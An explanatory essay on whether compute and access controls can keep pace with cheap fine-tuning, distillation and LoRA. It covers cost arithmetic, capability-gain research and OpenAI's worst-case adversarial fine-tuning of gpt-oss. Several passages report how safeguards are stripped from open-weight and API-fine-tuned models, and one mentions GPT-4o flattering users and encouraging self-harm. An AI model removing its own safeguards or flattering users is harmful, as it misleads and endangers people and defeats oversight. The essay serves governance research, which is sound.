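# Whether compute and model controls on AI can keep pace with cheap fine-tuning and specialisation

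## What do compute and model controls regulate, and why is cheap adaptation a problem for them?

Compute and model controls are the rules and technical measures that governments and developers use to try to limit who can build, obtain or misuse powerful AI models. Some apply to the computer chips needed for training, while others govern who may use a finished model, what it refuses to do and where copies of it may circulate. Many of these controls rely on the high cost of building a capable model, which keeps the number of developers small enough that a regulator can hope to know them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing an existing model, known as adaptation, costs far less, and it is an open question how far the controls remain effective once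 a model has been adapted.

### From chips to use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

Developers train leading models by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chip controls restrict access to this hardware before a model exists. The United States, for example, began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Controls can also work through companies that rent out chips over the internet, since these companies can check who their customers are.

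The chips first carry out pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed of the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand such chips at full speed would therefore need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the total above which the EU's AI Act presumes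 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Legal definitions like this one apply to the pre-training run, or to the developer's forecast of it, and impose duties such as testing and reporting for models above the threshold.

Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond in any particular way. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images or examples of good answers and polite refusals. Safeguards in the weights come from fine-tuning, and also from pre-training if the developer removed dangerous material from the data.

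Two other techniques start from an existing model. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by using the teacher's outputs as training data. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy.

A developer can then release the model as closed or open-weight. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and customers send requests to a hosted service, often through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some releases fall between the two, and some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through the API. Access controls apply to closed models, because the developer can check who the customer is, watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. *Open Technical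 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could do nothing comparable with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

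Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. A single request takes very little computing compared with training, although a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more over time than the training run did. The last layer of control applies at this stage and covers distribution and use. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down harmful models, courts can hold the people who deploy a model liable, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not an AI model was involved.

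### Why regulators chose compute

AI development has three main technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published, while compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large clusters are hard to hide, and they calculate that one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and few firms can make the best ones. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre class and below, and Samsung held the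 rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML.

Training compute is also convenient for lawmakers because a developer can work it out in advance, whereas tests of what a model can do can't be run until the model exists. A common rule of thumb for today's language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A planned model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's line.

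Compute controls make sense only if compute is connected with ability. The connection comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, falls as a power of the compute used to train it. In the simplest form, L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the training compute and α is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion.

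The relationship between loss and useful or dangerous ability is much less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, the smaller models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk depends on other things too, including who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

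*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report, or of checking that nobody had evaded a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation. The US threshold of 10^26 operations ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order containing it.

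Most products face rules on their sale and use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI regulators must also act upstream, on training, because training is large and visible while use is hard to see. One copy of a model runs on comparatively little hardware, copies travel easily, and a single use may do disproportionate harm, as when somebody designs a pathogen and passes the design on. The argument is reasonable, but if small-scale use of a model is nearly invisible, small-scale alteration of it is likely to be nearly invisible too. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that changes after training that take little compute can make a model less safe, and that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get.

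### The condition that upstream control has to meet

A control on the first large training run therefore works only if later, cheaper steps cannot turn a permitted or published model into a dangerous one.

A model may be "permitted" because it fell below a threshold and nobody examined it, or because its developer tested it and judged the risk acceptable. Either way, the judgement concerns the model as it was at the time. Adaptation can then remove restraint, so that the model does what it could already do but had learned to refuse, or add abilities it lacked. Removing restraint should be easier, since models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, as Casper and colleagues note, and fine-tuning a model to refuse does not reliably erase what it knows.

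Either change adds little to a compute count. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. They recommend leaving it out of the total, partly because so many developers fine-tune the same base model that measuring every version again would be unworkable. Leaving it out is sensible administratively, but it means the count stays the same when fine-tuning changes the model.

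OpenAI checked something close to this condition before it published the gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible. Its performance rose, most of all in biology, but on average stayed below that of o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. The researchers accepted that the release might add some biological risk but judged that it would not significantly advance the frontier.

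That test compared the altered model with what was already available, an approach that policy writers call marginal risk. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. The OpenAI researchers expected that, if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models could reach the capability level that the company classes as "High" risk.

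### Four routes to a dangerous model

Discussions of cheap adaptation often run together four activities that need different materials and leave different people in a position to interfere.

Anyone with some data and modest hardware can download an open-weight model and alter it offline, without asking anyone's permission. They can easily switch off any filter the developer shipped alongside the weights, and they can change the safeguards inside the weights through further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

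Copying a closed model through its outputs is distillation without the owner's consent. The copier sends the service a great many questions and trains a student model on the answers, without ever holding the original weights. The provider has a record of this traffic and a chance to notice the copying, but cannot control the student model once it exists. Weight theft differs because the thief gets the original model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

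A developer can also train a small specialised model from scratch. This is not strictly adaptation, because there is no parent model, so access rules and safeguards in other developers' weights do not affect it. Like adaptation, though, it can escape a compute threshold because it uses little compute. The 2023 US executive order tried to address this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

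The remaining route is to fine-tune a closed model through the provider's own service. The customer supplies the training data, and the provider does the training and keeps the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) emphasises this route, citing an experiment that used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. It concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. The experiment shows that keeping weights private does not by itself protect a model's safeguards if the provider sells fine-tuning. But the conclusion goes further than this evidence, because a provider can inspect the data a customer uploads, test the altered model before serving it, and close the account or end the service when something goes wrong. It can do none of these things to a copy running on someone else's computer.

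Evidence about one route is therefore of little use in judging the others. A provider that catches every attempt at distillation has done nothing about open weights, and a perfect safeguard against tampering with open weights would not stop anyone from training their own small biological model.

### What it means for a control to work

Few controls of any kind stop everyone, but a control can still be effective if some people get past it. It can prevent an adaptation, delay it, make it detectable or raise its cost, and it can do so against some actors and not others.

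Controls probably can't prevent harmful fine-tuning of models whose weights have been published. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". How onerous it needs to be depends on who is attempting it. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted. Ansari sorts opponents into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. He requires hardware controls to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, following the example of nuclear site inspections, which aim to expose cheating.

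Delay is the hardest of these effects to value. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that if only a few developers have a new ability at first, they and others may have time to understand it and prepare defences before it spreads. How much a year's delay is worth depends on whether people such as vaccine makers and software maintainers use the year to prepare.

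## What does it cost to adapt an existing model?

The cost of adapting a model depends mostly on how large the model is, how much text it trains on and whether it has to generate that text itself. A small fine-tuning job on a mid-sized model can cost about $20 in chip rental, while large-scale reinforcement learning can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token is usually written

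C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If the model goes through the same data three times, the tokens count three times.

The six comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction using one multiplication and one addition per weight, so each token takes about 2N operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or 4N. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the formula this way. It leaves out the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, because this is usually small when texts are short, so the estimate is somewhat low for training on very long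 texts.

Take a model with 32 billion weights. Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

and fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens needs

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Fine-tuning a model of the same size takes 300,000 times less compute, entirely because it uses fewer tokens.

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume 40% of that speed, which would let one H100 finish the fine-tuning job in a little under seven hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals in mid-October 2026 averaged $2.74 per chip-hour on one index, and that the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices,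 an illustrative estimate for the job is $18 to $24. On the same assumptions, the pre-training run would take about two million H100-hours and cost $5.5 million to $7.1 million.

A rental price is only useful if there are chips to rent. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $2.82 an hour, close to the price of completed rentals, but the accompanying price history listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

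Memory is the other practical difficulty. Full fine-tuning also has to store, for every weight, a gradient (which way the weight should move, and how strongly) and two running averages of past gradients. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the extra numbers add 384 gigabytes at four bytes each. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so the seven hours of work would need at least six chips running together for just over an hour.

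### How LoRA reduces the memory needed

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, gets round most of this memory problem. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning changes every number in such a matrix W, whereas LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + γBA

The constant γ sets the size of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W, but A and B together contain only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W.

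Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Training changes A and B but not W. Afterwards, the user can permanently add γBA to W or keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, that anyone with the base model can load.

The training program needs gradients and running averages only for A and B, which eliminates nearly all of the 384 gigabytes. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible, says full fine-tuning takes roughly ten times as much hardware as running the model. LoRA takes only slightly more hardware than running it.

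The saving in computation is much smaller. The forward pass still goes through all of W, and the backward pass must still carry the error back through W to reach earlier layers. LoRA skips only calculating a gradient for W itself. For a square matrix with n rows, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA at rank r takes 2n² + 6nr. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains under 1% of the numbers but needs 67% of the computation, so the cost of the example job would fall to about $12 to $16.

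For some years it was unclear whether LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example and ended at the same loss, but only when applied to all the layers. Applying it only to the attention matrices, as the original 2021 paper had recommended, gave worse results even with the same number of trainable weights. LoRA also fell behind when a dataset held more information than the adapter could store and, in some tests, when the model processed many examples per update.

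In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. When models were trained this way on mathematical reasoning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines' explanation is that the model learns little from each attempt. If the only feedback is right or wrong, an attempt supplies about one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

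These results come from fairly small models, and for ordinary fine-tuning the researchers measured loss rather than performance on real tasks. But the method is easy to try. Hugging Face has a guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, to reproducing the experiments with its own training library.

### Distillation and who pays for the teacher

Fine-tuning needs good examples, which are expensive if people have to write them. Distillation gets them from a stronger model, the teacher, and uses them to train another model, the student. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that the compute behind a distilled model includes training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student. The student's developer pays for the outputs and the student's training, while the teacher's developer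 has already paid for the teacher, whether or not it agreed to the copying.

Running the teacher can take more computation than training the student. Generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a teacher with 320 billion parameters would need 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP to write the 50 million tokens in the earlier example. That is more than three times the computation needed to train the 32-billion-parameter student on them, but a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the teacher.

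Generating training data takes more compute, relative to training itself, when a model learns mostly from another model's output. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, using GPT-4o, took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. An older example of learning from another model is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT language model. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% excludes BERT's own training, which DistilBERT depended on.

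### Documented costs, from $20 upwards

One of the best-documented cheap adaptations is s1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven H100-hours, and the model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 H100-hours and brought no substantial gain over the smaller set.

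Others have used more data. Bespoke Labs, a start-up, fine-tuned its own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 17,000 examples. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, used about 800,000 to make distilled versions of R1. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled version outperformed s1, and left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. If training time rises in proportion to the number of examples, as it did between the two s1 runs, training on 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 H100-hours. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek's examples may have been longer or shorter, and DeepSeek may have trained on them for a different number of passes.

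Much smaller models take even less compute to adapt. Shekswess's *tiny reasoning language model* describes a model with 135 million weights that was trained first on ordinary conversation, then on conversation with written-out reasoning, and finally to prefer better reasoning over worse. Training it on each token takes about 240 times less compute than training a 32-billion-parameter model. By the same formula, an H100 running at 40% of full speed would get through 50 million tokens in under two minutes, although a chip rarely reaches that speed on a model this small.

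Large-scale reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts in total. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result, since at one bit per attempt, the 5.3 million bits would fit in a small adapter. But the model would still have to generate all the attempts.

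If the 32-billion-parameter model made the same number of attempts at 10,000 tokens each, it would generate about 5.3 × 10^10 tokens. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the total is 8 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.3 × 10^10), or about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about 1,400 times the compute used in the fine-tuning example. It would take about 9,500 H100-hours at 40% of full speed, and probably more in practice because chips tend to run less efficiently when they generate text.

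DeepSeek has published a training cost of $294,000 for R1 itself. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the figure appeared in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article, along with the number of chips used, 512 Nvidia H800s. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* adds that training took 80 hours and that industry experts doubted the cost. Eighty hours on 512 chips is about 41,000 chip-hours, so $294,000 would work out to more than $7 per chip-hour. That is over twice the current rental price of an H100, so the figure probably covers more than the 80-hour run.

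The $294,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, V3. If that reinforcement learning cost $294,000, pre-training V3 would have cost about $1.5 million at the same price per unit of compute. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives estimates for V3 that start in the tens of millions. Either Epoch AI's fraction is too high or the two figures cover different work.

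The table puts these jobs on the October 2026 rental prices of $2.74 to $3.53 per H100-hour, except for DeepSeek's own figure.

| Job | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Example: fine-tuning 32 billion weights on 50 million tokens | about 7 | $18–24 |
| s1, 1,000 examples | about 7 | $19–24 |
| s1 team's run on 59,000 examples | 394 | $1,080–1,390 |
| Estimate for 800,000 examples | about 5,300 | $15,000–19,000 |
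| Example: reinforcement learning with 5.3 million attempts | about 9,500 | $26,000–34,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, starting from V3 | used H800s | $294,000 |
| Example: pre-training 32 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | about 2 million | $5.5–7.1 million |

Heim and Koessler give 1% of pre-training compute as a typical figure for fine-tuning, but the range is very wide. The small job in the example uses about 0.0003%. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It found that reasoning training could soon make up most of the training compute of leading models. Matching that stage of training on a downloaded base model would require a budget comparable with a leading developer's.

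### What the headline prices leave out

The largest cost these figures leave out is training the base model. The $294,000 for R1 doesn't include V3, and the roughly $20 for s1 doesn't include Qwen. This omission matters a great deal for estimating the cost of building such a model from scratch, but much less for judging what someone can do after downloading a base model, which is free.

Preparing the data also took far more work than the seven hours of training. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and asked Gemini for a worked solution to each. They then had two Qwen models attempt the questions to identify and discard the easy ones, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the attempts and sort the questions by subject. The selection seems to have helped. On the mathematics competition, s1 scored 50% and a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples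 scored 37%, although the test has only 30 questions, so the difference is four questions.

Developers also pay for runs that don't produce the final model. The s1 team needed several to find out which examples worked best, and one of these, on 59,000 examples, used 56 times as much chip time as the run behind the headline price. DeepSeek ran early experiments for R1 on smaller models, using older A100 chips. Reinforcement learning may also need a separate "reward model" to score the attempts, and Epoch AI notes that building one can involve generating millions of responses.

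Many of these costs fall on whoever does the work first. The s1 team published its data, code and weights, so another group can repeat the training for about $20, or download the weights and spend nothing on training. A group that wants an ability nobody has published has to find its own data and pay for its own failed attempts.

Skilled staff and evaluation are harder to copy. Ten researchers wrote the s1 paper, and their salaries would have far exceeded the chip rental. Their model was also easy to test, because competition answers are whole numbers. Only 54% of the worked solutions in their training set were correct, but test scores showed that the model improved anyway. In a field such as laboratory biology, checking whether a fine-tuned model's instructions are correct may require an expert's time or an experiment, and either would cost far more than seven hours on an H100.

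## How much ability can cheap adaptation add?

On some kinds of task, fine-tuning can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in pre-training would, and occasionally more. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning lets the model do anything new. Most evidence suggests a cheaply adapted model is still limited by the model it started from, or by a stronger model it learned from.

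### Three kinds of improvement

Adaptation can draw out an ability that a model already has but uses unreliably or refuses to use. It can improve a narrow skill, such as solving mathematics problems, by supplying knowledge or practice that pre-training didn't. Or it can raise general ability, making the model better at many tasks that have little to do with the new training data.

You can't tell from a higher test score which of these happened. The s1 model's rise from 27% to 50% on a mathematics competition could have come from any of them, although its 1,000 training examples were probably too few to teach it much mathematics.

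The difference matters for regulation. If adaptation only draws out existing ability, a developer can find that ability by trying to draw it out before release. Gains in narrow skills are harder to anticipate, because the developer has to guess which skills other people will train. If cheap adaptation could raise general ability without limit, controlling large training runs would achieve little, because small ones would eventually produce equally capable models.

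### Measuring improvement in units of pre-training

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a translation test are not the same amount of progress. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an improvement such as fine-tuning, and an unimproved model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

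CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement was worth as much, on that test, as five times the pre-training.

Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM language model fine-tuned on scientific papers. The 8-billion-weight Minerva outscored the ordinary 540-billion-weight PaLM on two sets of difficult mathematics and science problems. Both sizes of PaLM were trained on 780 billion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the 8-billion-weight model took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train and the 540-billion-weight model about 2.5 × 10^24. Fine-tuning therefore improved scores on these problems by at least as much as a 67-fold increase in the original training compute.

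Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers on fourteen techniques rather than running their own experiments. The techniques included fine-tuning, better prompts, access to tools and ways of choosing among several answers. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

The gains varied widely by task, even for a single model. Toolformer is a small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. RETRO looks up similar passages in a database as it writes. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and Orca is a model with 13 billion weights trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

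| Model | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | none in translation |
| Minerva | about 10% | over 67 on two difficult problem sets | under 9 on two easier ones |
| RETRO | under 3.3% | 43 at predicting text from Wikipedia | almost none on two other collections |
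| InstructGPT | about 0.3% | over 3,900 at following instructions | none on many language tests |
| Orca | about 2.5% | about 10 across a range of tests | no separate figure |

InstructGPT's large gain was measured by people's preferences between answers, which its training optimised. It showed no gain on many other tests, which suggests that the training mostly drew out what GPT-3 could already do. Prompting gives even clearer evidence that a large gain needn't involve new ability. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model given a few solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-weight version without examples. Adding the examples had at least the same effect as making the model 26 times larger, without changing any weights.

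Orca is the best candidate in this group for a broad improvement, since it roughly matched ChatGPT on a wide range of tests. But Orca and ChatGPT came from different model families, and Davidson and colleagues had to guess how much compute ChatGPT had used. Orca also needed a stronger model to learn from, so the same method can't improve the strongest existing model.

There are good reasons to distrust the largest figures. The 540-billion-weight version of PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier to beat. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. And a very high gain may only mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from PaLM's scores to get an exact figure of 1,700 for Minerva on one problem set, but they considered some of these extrapolated estimates implausibly high. They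 also doubted that the gains from several techniques multiply when the techniques are combined.

Even a modest gain of 10 would let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match, on the affected tasks, an unimproved model at the EU's threshold of 10^25. The fine-tuning might add 1% to the first model's compute count.

Training models to reason has since produced gains at least as striking. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% to the training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI expects that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Part of the improvement comes from o1 writing out much longer reasoning when it answers, which takes extra compute each time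 the model is run.

### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

OpenAI and DeepSeek built their reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training might raise a model's scores by making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally, though many people took the rising scores as evidence that the models were discovering new ways to reason.

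Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

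| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Trained model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model looks eight times better on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solves half as many problems as before. In a real experiment, researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one correct answer.

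Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 450 steps. On unseen competition problems, its score with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Results were similar on a sample of programming problems, except that the trained model solved one problem that the base model had missed.

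A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In the 2024 competition, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

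The loss of coverage was often small. After 150 training steps, models trained with the six algorithms tested scored between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning failed to add new solutions than that it removed many old ones.

NVIDIA researchers reached a different conclusion in a project called ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the longer training could expand the range of problems models could solve. But after thousands of steps, the gains shrank, and performance then stalled or began to decline. Length alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues saw coverage get worse between 150 and 450 steps. They left open whether a model trained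 on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) helps to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on the hardest problems. In the usual method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt is compared with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from them. Zhou calculates that a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92.3% chance of failing all eight of eight attempts. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights, which may make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer.

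Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-weight model. On problems where the base model failed all of a few trial attempts, training kept the model's behaviour close to the base model's instead of trying to improve it. Over three training runs, this gave better scores than ordinary reinforcement learning, both with one attempt and with many. The study is a single-author workshop paper only on mathematics, and Zhou accepts that the method preserves existing solutions without finding new ones.

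In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got models past this limit, but with outside help. They identified problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256. A teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and the model trained on them before undergoing reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Compared with the base models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the guided version raised it by 9.8.

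The amount of help was tiny, so the result matters to anyone hoping that a weak base model will stay weak. It also fits Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation, in which a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Cheap training can therefore add solutions that a base model almost never finds, provided that another source can supply them. These experiments all used small models and mostly mathematics problems, and a model that fails to solve a problem in 256 attempts might still solve it on the thousandth.

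The distinction between new ability and better odds of a correct answer may matter less to users than to researchers. Making 256 attempts is useful only if the user can easily recognise the correct one. A programmer can do this by running the code, but a person asking for laboratory advice has no quick check. For that person, a model that is right 28% of the time instead of 10% is much more useful, even if it has gained no new ability.

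### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Mathematics scores are a poor guide to how much harm an adapted model could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, examined that harm more directly. It compared the model's capabilities with those of models already available, and examined how much further a determined attacker could push it in biology and cybersecurity. The hypothetical attacker had real expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

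The researchers compared their altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing requests and from web browsing.

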